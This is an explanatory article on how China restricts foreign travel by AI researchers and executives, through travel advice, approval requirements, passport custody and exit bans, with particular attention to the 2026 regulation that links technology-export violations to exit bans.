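# Exit controls and passport restrictions on Chinese AI researchers and executives

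## How China controls who leaves, and why it matters for AI labs

Exit controls are the rules and practices by which a state decides who may leave its territory. China inspects every departing traveller at the border, and citizens may leave only after officers have examined their passport or other travel document and given permission. The National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013, sets out this procedure. It protects citizens' legitimate right to leave and enter the country, but Article 12 lists the circumstances in which they may not leave. The law counts travel from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan as leaving.

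Chinese institutions have for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Since early 2025, journalists have described similar restrictions on people at private AI companies, repeatedly naming DeepSeek, Alibaba and Manus. DeepSeek, founded in 2023 and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. Its backers now include a state AI investment fund, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family of models. Manus is an AI start-up with Chinese roots and headquarters in Singapore. In April 2026, Chinese officials ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus and stopped the start-up's co-founders from leaving China.

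### The bodies involved

The National Immigration Administration, which is under the Ministry of Public Security, issues passports and runs border checks. Its officers carry out exit bans, but the decision to impose one usually comes from a court, a ministry or, in some cases, a provincial government.

The Ministry of Commerce oversees technology exports, meaning transfers of technology out of China by trade, investment or cooperation. Since 15 September 2026 it has also had an explicit role in deciding who may leave the country. Order 841, a regulation of the State Council (China's cabinet), allows the ministry and other central departments to stop a citizen from leaving if they have broken export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the Chinese text beside an English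 version that an editor prepared from an AI translation.

The same regulation gives provincial governments a narrower power to bar residents from leaving if they have committed offences abroad against national security and an embassy or similar body has verified the facts. Provincial governments' informal influence over AI companies may matter more. In the spring of 2025 the government of Zhejiang, the province where High-Flyer has its headquarters, began screening potential investors in DeepSeek before they could meet the company's leaders, according to The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*.

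The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning body, also reviews foreign investment, so AI companies deal with it when they raise money from foreign investors or sell to foreign buyers. In late April 2026, the NDRC and other agencies told Moonshot AI, StepFun, ByteDance and other leading developers to refuse American capital unless they first got clearance, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

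### Four measures that news reports merge

The mildest measure is advice not to travel. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to a Reuters summary in the Taipei Times (2025), officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would have them detained as bargaining chips, as happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. They also discouraged executives from visiting American allies unless absolutely necessary. The warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, and there was no official ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*.

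Border officers do not enforce such advice. A person with a valid passport can ignore it and board the plane, though officials expect executives who travel to report their plans beforehand and to explain afterwards what they did and whom they met. The advice seems to work at least some of the time. One founder of a major AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, though he may have had other reasons.

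Travel approval goes further, because the person must ask before each trip and may be refused. Both employers and government agencies can impose the requirement. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that agencies had begun to require people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). By September the requirement had extended to some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a second Bloomberg report, says that spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives need permission even for short trips. It adds that this is not a blanket ban, and that outsiders don't know whether the rule covers every restricted person's family. Requiring approval for relatives also gives the authorities leverage over researchers who are allowed to travel, since their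 families may have to stay behind.

The consequences of leaving without approval are clearest for public officials. Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write that failure to get an organisation's approval is generally an internal administrative matter, which the organisation handles under its own rules. It does not by itself give border officers a reason to stop anyone. The same should hold for a private company's staff, who would likely face trouble with their employer and with whichever agency asked for the approval. Even someone whose employer has approved the trip may be unable to leave, because another authority can still impose an exit ban.

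Under passport custody, an employer or other organisation keeps a person's passport and releases it only for approved trips. NDTV, citing The Information, reported in 2025 that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek employees, especially in research and development. Border officers do much of the enforcing, because they must turn back any citizen without a valid travel document. A researcher whose passport is in the company safe therefore cannot get through, even though no authority has made a decision about them.

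Passport custody is less complete than an exit ban because a researcher who recovers the passport can use it. Travel to Hong Kong and Macao requires a separate permit, so an employer that holds only the passport leaves that route open. A researcher might also report the passport lost and apply for another, but that would be a false statement, and under Order 841 immigration authorities may respond to false statements by refusing to issue documents or refusing exit. A researcher who demands the passport back is in a dispute with the employer but breaks no border rule.

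An exit ban is a competent authority's decision that a named person may not leave the country, and border officers enforce it. Under Order 841, that authority must promptly notify the immigration authorities. It must also tell the person in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress, unless this could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Because of these exceptions, some people may learn of a ban only at the airport.

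The National People's Congress set fairly small penalties for people who try to get past border inspection despite an exit ban: a fine of 1,000 to 5,000 yuan or, in serious cases, five to ten days in detention and possibly a fine of up to 10,000 yuan. Anyone who helps them faces up to 15 days' detention. The operator of an aircraft or ship that carries barred people out is fined 5,000 to 10,000 yuan per person. Conduct that amounts to a crime can be prosecuted. Under Order 841, a person who has served detention for leaving illegally may then face a new ban of six months to three years. A well-paid researcher could easily afford the fines. The ban works because every lawful route out goes past a border officer who has the person's name.

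Advice against travel and passport custody work partly because officials can seek a formal exit ban. Article 12 lets central government departments bar a citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests. If a founder ignores advice to stay in China, the official who gave it can ask a department to consider a ban, and the founder knows this. But the founder is legally free to leave until a department imposes one, so a report that calls advice or passport custody an "exit ban" wrongly implies that a department has already done so.

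### What a lab's people know

An AI company's most valuable work includes model weights, code and tacit knowledge. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. The code for training and running models is also easy to copy. Tacit knowledge is harder to move because it is unwritten know-how that people pass on mainly by working together.

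Training a large language model is one example. Thousands of chips run for weeks while engineers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss should fall gradually, but occasionally it jumps. Engineers can wait, because many jumps fade by themselves, or they can return to a saved copy of the model and skip the data that came just before the jump. They can also make the adjustments at each training step smaller or look for a faulty chip. Someone who has seen many jumps may recognise the kind from the shape of the curve. The company's code will probably preserve the fix that worked, but is much less likely to preserve the ones that failed or the reason the engineer suspected the hardware before the data.

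DeepSeek released R1's weights openly, so a foreign rival did not need to lure away an employee to get them. The travel restrictions on its researchers must therefore mostly protect unpublished work and what the researchers know.

Suppose, then, that a government wanted to hand a private lab to a national project, or to an international one that several states run together. It could seize the weights and the code. It would also need the people who know how to use and extend them, and whether it would get them depends on three separate questions:

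1. Can the state stop a particular person from leaving?
2. Do researchers in fact stay in the country?
3. Do those whom the state keeps share what they know?

Even a state that can stop anyone at the airport cannot use its border controls to hold a researcher who is already abroad and decides not to return. Most researchers who stay may do so because of salaries, family or interesting work, in which case exit controls explain little. Damien Ma, the director of the research centre Carnegie China, leans towards that view. Nusca quotes him telling the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks".

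Retention here means only that a researcher remains in China. An engineer who leaves DeepSeek for Alibaba counts as retained, as does one who leaves AI altogether, though a project that took over DeepSeek would have lost both. It is harder still to tell whether engineers who stay would share what they know with a new team. An exit ban can keep them in the country, but a resentful engineer can answer every question and still not volunteer useful information, such as why the last training run failed.

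### Kinds of evidence

Legal texts are the firmest evidence of how China controls who leaves. They establish who may decide, on what grounds and with what notice, but officials may leave a legal power unused or restrict travel without invoking it. Song and Guan read Order 841 as ruling out an exit ban based on occupation or employer alone, while Bloomberg's sources describe people who need travel approval because of the work they do. Both accounts can be true because exit bans and travel approval are different measures. Official reassurance is weaker evidence than the law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wrote that the new rules target people in illegal cross-border activities and leave ordinary travellers alone, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), but a researcher at Alibaba could infer little from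 that about a planned conference trip.

Reports of individual cases show that the authorities use their powers, and sometimes show whom they target. Counts of exit bans are less reliable. People who have not tried to travel may not know they are banned, and those who do know have reasons to keep quiet, so a tally of public cases will tend to be too low. It probably also overrepresents well-known people and foreigners.

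Almost everything public about restrictions inside AI companies comes from journalists who quote anonymous sources. The Information cited three people familiar with DeepSeek when it reported that executives had forbidden some research staff to travel freely. That is respectable sourcing, but The Decoder pointed out that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from management or the government, or how many of about 130 employees it covered. Reuters relayed Bloomberg's May 2026 report but noted that it could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Accounts of the Bloomberg report also differ. Reuters's summary mentions approval before trips, while The Next Web wrote that researchers had to surrender their passports and called this "in practice, an exit ban". Articles that repeat the Bloomberg story are not independent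 evidence, and the story nearest to the original sources deserves the most weight.

For the second question, researchers can use career data assembled from publications, degrees and employment records. These data can show where large numbers of people work and how that changes over the years, but not why a given person stayed. They also lag behind events, so restrictions that began in 2025 and 2026 will take time to appear in them. There is hardly any direct evidence from AI on the third question, so historical studies of scientists whom states kept from leaving have to substitute for it. The outcomes of those cases are known, and the archives are often open. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, because a method for stabilizing a training run may be easier to pass on, or go out of date faster, than the skills that mattered in an older weapons laboratory.

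## Exit bans in Chinese statutes

Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law is the main list of reasons for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving the country. Any one of its six items is enough. Some apply automatically, while others need a decision by a court or a ministry.

### Article 12, item by item

Item 1 covers people who have no valid travel document, or who refuse or evade inspection. The officer at the counter applies it on the spot. Passport custody relies on this item, because people whose passports are being held have no valid travel document to present.

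Item 2 covers people who have not finished serving a criminal sentence, and suspects and defendants in criminal cases. It sets no further condition, so it applies however minor the alleged crime is. This gives the police considerable power, because they open most criminal cases. Some officers have used it to help one side in a business dispute. *困于笼中* (2023), a study of exit bans by the human rights organisation Safeguard Defenders, describes Taiwanese entrepreneurs whose local partners reported a contract dispute as contract fraud, after which police took the entrepreneurs' travel documents. In 2020 the Supreme People's Procuratorate told prosecutors nationwide to have police withdraw cases that the police had opened to interfere in civil disputes.

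Item 3 bars a person from leaving only if they are involved in an unsettled civil case and a court has decided that they may not leave. The law does not define "unsettled". A Taiwanese lawyer who has handled several such cases told Safeguard Defenders that no other Chinese law, regulation or judicial interpretation defines it either.

Item 4 bars people from leaving China if a court has punished them for border offences, or if another country has sent them back for leaving China illegally or for living or working abroad illegally. The ban lasts until their no-exit period ends. It is likely to affect few AI researchers.

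Item 5 is the ground that best fits a researcher with a clean record. It applies to citizens who may endanger national security and interests, once a competent department of the State Council has decided not to let them leave. Because the item says "may", the department does not have to show that the person has broken a law or plans to. The item sets no maximum duration for the ban, and the statute defines neither "security" nor "interests". The Chinese text joins the two with a word that usually means "and", while a common English translation has "or". A lawyer could argue from the Chinese that the department must find a danger to both, but the terms are so broad that the argument would rarely help.

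The National Security Law of 2015 widens the ground for exit bans by defining national security to include sustainable economic and social development and the state's other major interests. A separate article covers the security of important technologies. A ministry that wanted to stop an engineer from taking unpublished training methods to a foreign company could easily fit the case under item 5.

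Under the item, only central departments such as the Ministry of Public Security or the Ministry of State Security may decide to impose a ban, not a city police bureau or an employer. It is less clear who decides in practice. When the human rights lawyer Tang Jitian tried to fly to Japan in June 2021 to see his daughter, who was in a coma, an airport officer told him that Beijing police had barred him on national security grounds. Police in Guizhou told the activist Lu Yuyu that the Ministry of Public Security had made the decision and that they could do nothing about it. Local police might propose bans for the ministry to approve, which would satisfy the text, or they might act alone. A traveller at the airport has no way to tell which.

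Article 28 covers foreigners and has no national-security item. China does not recognise dual nationality, so item 5 does not apply to a Chinese-born researcher who has become a citizen of another country. A criminal case, a civil case or another statute could still prevent them from leaving China.

### The open-ended final item

Item 6 of Article 12 covers "other circumstances" in which laws or administrative regulations forbid a person to leave. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes laws, and the State Council can issue administrative regulations without a vote in the legislature. New grounds for exit bans can therefore be added without amending Article 12.

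The number of Chinese laws that mention exit bans grew from ten in 2018 to at least 14 by early 2023, according to Safeguard Defenders. The additions include the Supervision Law and laws on organised crime, telecom fraud and futures trading. Later in 2023, Safeguard Defenders raised its count to at least 15 to include the amended Counter-Espionage Law.

Regulations have also added grounds for exit bans. The National Development and Reform Commission's *全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025 年版）* (2025), a national list of penalties for people and companies that fail to meet legal obligations, cites Article 59 of the State Council's regulation on customs penalties. If a company has not paid what it owes after a customs penalty and offers no security, officers can stop its legal representative or its head from leaving. This rule could apply to an AI company that misdeclared imported chips. Order 841 is the latest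 example of a regulation adding grounds, and lawyers at Han Kun list its technology-export provision among those it adds to Article 12.

Item 6 covers only bans based on a law or an administrative regulation, which excludes a ministry's internal rules, provincial regulations and Communist Party documents. Agencies have not always respected this limit. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, drawing on a 2022 study by the scholar Song, reports that a wide range of government bodies have the power to restrict exit or have used it in practice. Some provisions do not make clear which agency decides, and some conflict with each other or with the Legislation Law, which governs who may make what kind of rule.

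Item 6 may conflict with the Legislation Law, under which only statutes can establish compulsory measures that restrict personal freedom. The conflict arises only if exit bans count as such measures, in which case the State Council should not be able to add new grounds for them. The State Council has acted on the narrower reading, that the phrase covers only detention and similar measures.

### Other laws that can stop a founder or researcher

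The table uses the amended article numbers, which often differ from those in older accounts. Safeguard Defenders, for example, cite Article 30 of the Supervision Law, which became Article 33 when amendments took effect in June 2025. None of these laws sets a standard of proof like those criminal courts apply, so the third column gives the condition that the authority must find.

| Law and article | Who decides | Condition | Time limit | Remedy |
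|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Procedure Law, Art. 266 | Court | The debtor has not carried out a judgment or other enforceable document | None; ends with payment, adequate security or the creditor's consent | Reconsideration by the next higher court, within ten days of receiving the decision |
| Tax Collection Law, Art. 44 | Tax authority | Tax or late fees are outstanding and the taxpayer has given no security | None; ends with payment or security | Administrative reconsideration or a lawsuit |
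| Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, Art. 15 | Court | The court has accepted a bankruptcy case against the company | Until the proceedings end | Ask the court for permission to travel |
| Criminal Procedure Law, Arts. 71 and 77 | Police, prosecutors or court | The person is a suspect or defendant on bail or under residential surveillance | 12 months for bail, six for residential surveillance | Apply to change or lift the measure |
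| Supervision Law, Art. 33 | Supervisory commission, with approval at provincial level or above | A person under investigation, or someone connected with the case, might flee abroad | Three months, renewable | Complain to the commission, then to the one above it |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Art. 33 | Ministry of State Security; provincial-level state security organs for espionage suspects | The citizen may harm national security or cause major loss to national interests after leaving, or the person is an espionage suspect | "A certain period" for citizens, with no maximum; none stated for suspects | Reconsideration, then a lawsuit, if the ban counts as a compulsory measure |

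The rules on debts are the most ordinary. The National People's Congress' *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), whose current version took effect in January 2024, lets courts restrict debtors who ignore a judgment from leaving China. When the debtor is a company, the restriction can also apply to its legal representative, its main managers and anyone directly responsible for whether it pays. The NDRC's list shows that debtors whom a court has blacklisted for dishonesty, and the people who control or run a blacklisted company, can also lose the right to take planes and the fastest trains. The founder of a start-up with a large unpaid judgment might therefore have trouble travelling within China as well as abroad.

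Once a court accepts a bankruptcy case, the company's legal representative may not leave their place of residence without the court's permission, and the court can extend this restriction to finance staff and other managers. The restriction also rules out travel abroad without permission, even if nobody has issued an exit ban. This rule may soon change, because lawmakers began reviewing a second draft of a revised bankruptcy law in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026).

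A founder can end a debt-based exit ban by paying the debt or giving security, but the Supervision Law offers no equivalent. Supervisory commissions investigate corruption among officials and managers of state companies, so most staff at a private AI lab are not their usual targets. But the phrase "related persons" can cover the relatives of an official under investigation, or a private executive who did business with that official. Because the commissions are outside the court system, a barred person has to complain to the body that imposed the ban.

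Investigators may also act before they formally open a case. In a documentary that state television broadcast in 2019, the head of the National Supervisory Commission's international cooperation bureau said that measures to prevent escape should start before that point. This is hard to reconcile with a statutory article that covers people already under investigation or connected with an investigation.

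The Counter-Espionage Law overlaps with item 5 of Article 12. Its provision on future conduct applies only to Chinese citizens, but Safeguard Defenders point out that its provision on espionage suspects also applies to foreigners. The 2023 amendments widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to include documents, data and other materials related to national security and interests. A researcher suspected of passing unpublished training data to a foreign organisation could fall under this definition even if the data was never classified.

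### From the decision to the airport

Article 65 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law requires the body that imposes an exit ban to promptly notify the border inspection authorities. When the reason for the ban no longer applies, that body must withdraw the decision and notify them again. Unlike Order 841, Article 65 does not require anyone to tell the traveller.

Because of this gap, many people learn of their exit ban only at the airport. Safeguard Defenders interviewed 18 activists and relatives of activists who were under exit bans. Eight found out at the border, and four when they applied for a new passport or other travel document. Three saw in the immigration authority's app that their documents had become invalid. Police told only the remaining three, when they were released from prison or on bail. The sample is small and limited to activists and their relatives, so the proportions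 may not hold for executives. Courts in civil cases also usually do not tell people about their bans, and one Chinese scholar estimated that officers at Shanghai's Pudong airport alone stop thousands of unsuspecting people a year over civil disputes.

Secrecy helps investigators, because a suspect who knows that a ban is coming can try to leave before it takes effect. It also makes a ban hard to challenge. The activist Xiang Li tried to leave China four times between 2015 and 2017. An officer at the Beijing airport refused to name the authority responsible for her ban, and on her next attempt staff there said they did not know. An immigration office later named the Tianjin police, and officers at a land crossing near Hong Kong named the Beijing police.

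Border officers are not always told that someone has been barred from leaving China. Chen Yuzhen, whom police in Hainan had released on bail in 2020 and told not to go abroad, flew to South Korea that December on a student visa. Tang Zhishun, another activist, could not get his passport back from the Beijing police, who told him he was barred from leaving on national security grounds. He reported it lost, obtained a new one from a different office and left for the United States in 2021. In both cases, border officers evidently had no instruction to stop the person. The authorities would probably take more care over a well-known AI researcher.

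### Whether courts review a national-security ban

Under Chinese law, a person can challenge an official decision by applying for administrative reconsideration, in which an agency reviews the decision and can revoke it if it lacks a legal basis, breaks procedure or is clearly inappropriate. A central ministry reviews its own decisions. The person can also sue under the Administrative Litigation Law, which requires the agency to prove that it acted lawfully. That law excludes acts of state such as defence and foreign affairs, but it has no general exception for national security. In theory, a court could therefore ask the Ministry of Public Security why it considers an engineer dangerous.

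The cases that Safeguard Defenders collected suggest that courts rarely consider whether an exit ban is justified. The activist Su Nan applied for reconsideration in August 2015, two days after officers stopped her from boarding a plane. When she got no reply, she went to the border inspection headquarters in Beijing and asked to see her file, but staff refused. She then sued in a district court and later in an intermediate court, but both declined to accept the case. Xiang Li's application for reconsideration also went unanswered, although the legal deadline was 60 days.

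Others never reached a court. Several could not find a lawyer to take the case, and one man dropped his planned lawsuit after a friend told him about someone who had gone to prison after trying to sue the police over an exit ban. These accounts come from people the authorities regard as political opponents. Courts might treat an engineer at Alibaba better, but there is no known judgment showing that they would.

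Negotiation has occasionally ended an exit ban. Safeguard Defenders knows of two people whose bans ended with help from security officials, one in 2011 and one in 2017. An AI researcher with a powerful employer might have more success using the company's government contacts than filing a lawsuit.

### The international right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict that right only by law, and only when it must do so for the sake of national security, public order, morals, public health or other people's rights. The restriction must also be consistent with the covenant's other rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1999 that restrictions must be proportionate and that laws must not give officials unlimited discretion. In an example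 close to the case of an AI researcher, it said a state may not keep someone in the country merely because they hold state secrets. Item 5 of China's Article 12 provides a legal basis for exit bans and names a permitted aim, but it does not require the ministry to show that a ban is necessary, and the term "interests" is much broader than any aim the covenant permits. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound as a full party would be. A signatory must still not defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but a researcher stopped in Beijing cannot enforce that duty in a Chinese court.

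## The 2026 regulation linking technology exports to exit bans

Order 841 explicitly makes breaking technology export rules a ground for an exit ban, unlike Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law. Premier Li Qiang signed the decree, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (Mok, 2026) dates the promulgation to 22 July, nine days before the government published the text. Most of the order's 19 articles concern other matters, such as travel warnings, the entry of foreigners and the agencies that help people get visas and passports. Article 4 contains three grounds for barring citizens from leaving, and Article 6 covers what the authorities must tell them.

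| Ground in Article 4 | Who decides | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The citizen has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the detention |
| The citizen has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the provincial government where the citizen lives once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years from the citizen's return to China |
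| The citizen has violated export-control, technology-trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce or another relevant central department | None stated |

The technology ground is the only one without a time limit, as *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) also points out. Under the statute, the department that imposed a ban must lift it once the reason for it no longer applies, but a possible danger has no obvious end. A barred researcher could argue that training methods from two years ago are obsolete, and the same department would be the first to judge that argument.

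The ban for offences abroad starts only when the person returns to China, so someone who expects such a ban has a good reason to stay away.

Article 3 lets immigration authorities ask people why they are travelling and demand documents and electronic data. The authorities can also refuse exit over false statements. *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, counts this power as a further ground for stopping citizens from leaving. It also says that an organisation that issues a false invitation letter faces a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan.

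### What the authorities must tell the person

According to Song and Guan (2026), also of Han Kun, the person must receive the written explanation required by Article 6 before the ban begins. The regulation does not set that order, so border officers may have the person's name before the person has the explanation. Officers who stop someone must pass on what the authority has told them, so they can give reasons only if the authority supplied them.

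In technology cases, the national-security exception to this duty could easily become the norm, because a ministry that has just found a possible danger to technological security will have little trouble arguing that an explanation might also affect national security.

### The three elements of the technology ground

A department can use the technology ground only against a Chinese citizen who has broken the relevant rules, and only if there is a possible danger to industrial or technological security. Some press accounts leave out the requirement of a violation. Asia Times (2026) lists people who break technology-trade rules and people who may endanger technological security as if either were enough. *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, opens by describing a ban on citizens "deemed a potential threat" to technology security,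 though it mentions violations further down. If a potential threat were enough, an engineer could be barred from leaving China because of what they know, without having broken any rule.

The new ground for exit bans applies only to Chinese citizens. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, points out in a note, *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), that the statute's separate article on foreigners could still apply to those who break export rules. Beijing regards people from Taiwan as Chinese citizens. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, told reporters that the new ground was a particular concern for Taiwanese who work in technology. China replied that the rules give Taiwanese better legal protection.

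The requirement of a violation is a researcher's main safeguard, but the Ministry of Commerce has considerable freedom under the text in finding one. An exit ban for document fraud applies only after the person has served a detention. The provision on technology exports mentions no earlier penalty, so the ministry can apparently find the violation and impose the ban in a single decision. The list of rules whose violation can lead to a ban is also open-ended. After export control and technology trade, the Chinese text adds *deng*, roughly "and so on", which might bring in the rules on sending data abroad.

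Danger is the easiest element to establish, because the regulation does not define industrial or technological security and requires only a possible danger. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times takes "may endanger" to mean that the authorities will act before any harm occurs. The provision does allow this, but only after a violation has happened. Song and Guan also read it as requiring that a person "has violated" the rules.

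### AI in the technology-export catalogue

Whether an AI researcher has broken the rules depends largely on a catalogue kept by the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The catalogue bans the export of technologies on its prohibited list and requires a licence to export those on its restricted list. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the December 2023 edition as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). That edition's 24 prohibited entries, none of which concerns AI models, include the making of Xuan paper for calligraphy, rare-earth refining and the encryption of satellite signals.

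AI appears on the restricted list, mainly because of a revision in August 2020. Han Kun's intellectual property department (2020), in *浅析我国的技术出口管理制度*, wrote that the changes mainly affected drones, 3D printing, self-driving vehicles, AI and software. The new AI entries covered three main areas:

- speech synthesis;
- "AI interactive interface" technology, which includes speech recognition, voice wake-up and interactive understanding;
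- personalised recommendations based on data analysis, an entry that many observers took to be aimed at TikTok's algorithm.

The latest known revision of the catalog, in July 2025, added no AI technologies. It added one technology, for making battery cathode materials, removed three and modified one, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

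No entry mentions training large language models. The closest is probably "interactive understanding", which an official could interpret broadly enough to cover a chatbot. A method for keeping a training run stable would be harder to include, since it has nothing to do with how people interact with the finished model.

When the ministries revised the catalogue in 2025, their announcement put technologies with both civilian and military uses under the separate export-control system. The Export Control Law, which governs that system, has a catch-all clause that requires a licence even for unlisted technology if the exporter knows, or should know, that the export may endanger national security. The ministry could use this clause against someone who sends unpublished training code abroad, but it would have to explain why that person should have known of the risk.

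The technology ground fits some other industries much better. An engineer who helps a foreign plant refine rare earths is passing on a prohibited technology, so the violation is fairly clear. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times expect the clause to target electric-vehicle batteries, solar panels and rare earths, where foreign companies have hired Chinese engineers to get around controls on equipment.

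### Can knowledge in someone's head be an export?

Chinese export controls can apply to technology that has never been written down. The State Council's *技术进出口管理条例* (2020), the regulation on technology trade, lists technical secrets and technical services among the things that people can export through trade, investment or cooperation. An engineer in Shenzhen who explains an unpublished speech-recognition method to a paying client in Germany by video call is probably making a restricted export, even if the client never receives a file.

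The Export Control Law (*中华人民共和国出口管制法*, 2020) is broader in one respect. It covers Chinese citizens supplying controlled items, including technical data, to foreign organisations and individuals, even when the recipient is in China. A conversation in Beijing with a visiting foreign researcher could therefore be covered if it dealt with a controlled technology.

A researcher who leaves China knowing a training method transfers it only when they explain it to someone. Even then, it is unclear whether an ordinary job with a foreign employer counts as trade, investment or cooperation. Han Kun's intellectual property department noted that the definition is rough and open to two readings. Companies usually ask whether a Chinese party is transferring technology to a foreign one. But the wording could also cover any technology created in China that leaves the country, in which case a Chinese company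 might be exporting when it shares a method with its own staff abroad.

Order 837, a regulation on outbound investment, has made part of this clearer since 1 July 2026. The passage that Chen, Duan and Xie quote forbids moving prohibited technologies abroad by posting technical staff, organising people to work in other countries, giving technical guidance or arranging training. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化*, read the regulation more broadly, as applying technology export limits in general to such postings and training. The broader reading matters for AI companies because AI technologies are on the restricted list, not the prohibited one. Order 837 deals with investors who organise these moves, so it does not obviously cover an engineer who resigns and finds a job abroad.

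### Three invented cases

The following people are all Chinese citizens, so each case turns on the violation and the danger.

For example, a researcher from a Hangzhou lab might plan to present a paper in Canada that the lab published months ago, together with the model's weights. Foreign readers would already have both, so the talk would transfer nothing new, and a lecture is hard to describe as trade, investment or cooperation. Without a violation, the ministry could not use the technology ground to stop the researcher from leaving, however valuable the researcher might be.

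The conversations around the talk are riskier than the talk itself. Over dinner, a foreign professor might ask why the lab gave up an earlier design, and a full answer would include unpublished know-how. That answer would be a violation only if the technology were subject to controls. A careful company would agree in advance on what the researcher may discuss, and Song and Guan recommend setting such limits clearly and keeping written records. The company could also refuse the trip. Even without a violation, a central department could invoke item 5 of Article 12.

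If an engineer leaves a Beijing lab for a firm in Singapore and uploads the lab's unpublished training code to the new employer's server before flying out, a foreign company gains a technical secret from China, and it is easy to argue that this is dangerous. Song and Guan list cloud storage, remote access and portable devices among the possible routes for a controlled transfer, and they single out employees who join overseas competitors.

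The ministry would still have to name the rule that the engineer broke. If the code trains a speech-recognition system, the engineer probably needed a licence. If it trains a general language model, the ministry would have to read the interface entry broadly or rely on the catch-all clause. The case is weaker still if the code is only on the engineer's laptop at the airport, because nobody abroad has received it. The police might have a simpler option, because taking an employer's secret code can be a crime and criminal suspects are barred from leaving China.

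An engineer who takes no files is much harder to stop under the technology ground, because any violation would happen after they have left, when they explain the lab's methods to new colleagues in Singapore. A ban would matter only if they came home, perhaps for a week to see their parents. They could then be kept from leaving for years, as the technology ground has no time limit.

Suppose a founder moves 20 engineers from Wuhan to Singapore, transfers the company's software to a new Singaporean parent company and starts negotiating its sale to an American buyer. The definition of a technology export expressly includes transfers made through investment, as this one is. Han Kun's intellectual property department warned in 2020 that technology transfers in mergers and financing rounds may need an export review. According to Morrison Foerster, Order 837 also allows Chinese regulators to review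 deals between companies that are all registered abroad, if the deals could affect national security.

If the software includes a restricted technology and the founder did not obtain a licence, the ministry can point to a particular transfer and the person who ordered it. Of the three, this founder is the most likely target of the technology ground, if they are still in China. A founder who applies for the licence and waits for the answer before making the transfer has not committed that violation. An exit ban cannot stop the engineers who have already moved unless they return.

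### How much is new

Song and Guan argue that Order 841 changes fairly little. They read it as creating no new system of exit approval and as ruling out bans based on occupation or employer alone. In their view, item 5 of Article 12 already provided the legal basis for exit bans. Cheng Xiezhong, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, similarly told Asia Times that lawmakers cannot list every danger to national security and that the regulation specifies one of them.

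Others see the regulation as an expansion of exit controls. Zhou, who advises multinational companies at the law firm DLA Piper, writes that it widens the circumstances in which citizens may be barred from leaving. MLex's *China links export-control violations to exit-ban risk* (2026) describes it as an addition to the government's "enforcement toolkit". Shen, a Taiwanese official responsible for policy towards China, goes further and says that the rules "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal basis, while giving officials more discretion. His position gives him reasons to stress the threat, while Han Kun's lawyers have reasons to reassure clients who must keep doing business in China.

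The legal disagreement is partly about whether the technology ground falls under item 5 or item 6 of Article 12. Under item 5, the department must still find that the person's departure may endanger national security and interests, whereas under the open-ended item 6, a danger to industrial or technological security is enough. Officials said in a published answer to reporters, carried by the Chinese financial news service Zhitongcaijing (2026), that the regulation develops the grounds for exit bans under an authorisation in the statute. This supports the item 6 reading, though not conclusively.

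Either way, the technology ground hardly increases the number of people the state could stop from leaving. Item 5 already covers a researcher who has broken no rule. The claim in Asia Times that the authorities previously needed a criminal investigation to keep someone in China is therefore wrong. Officials barred the founders of Manus from leaving, for example, months before Order 841 existed. CISTEC mentions their case and concludes that the regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis.

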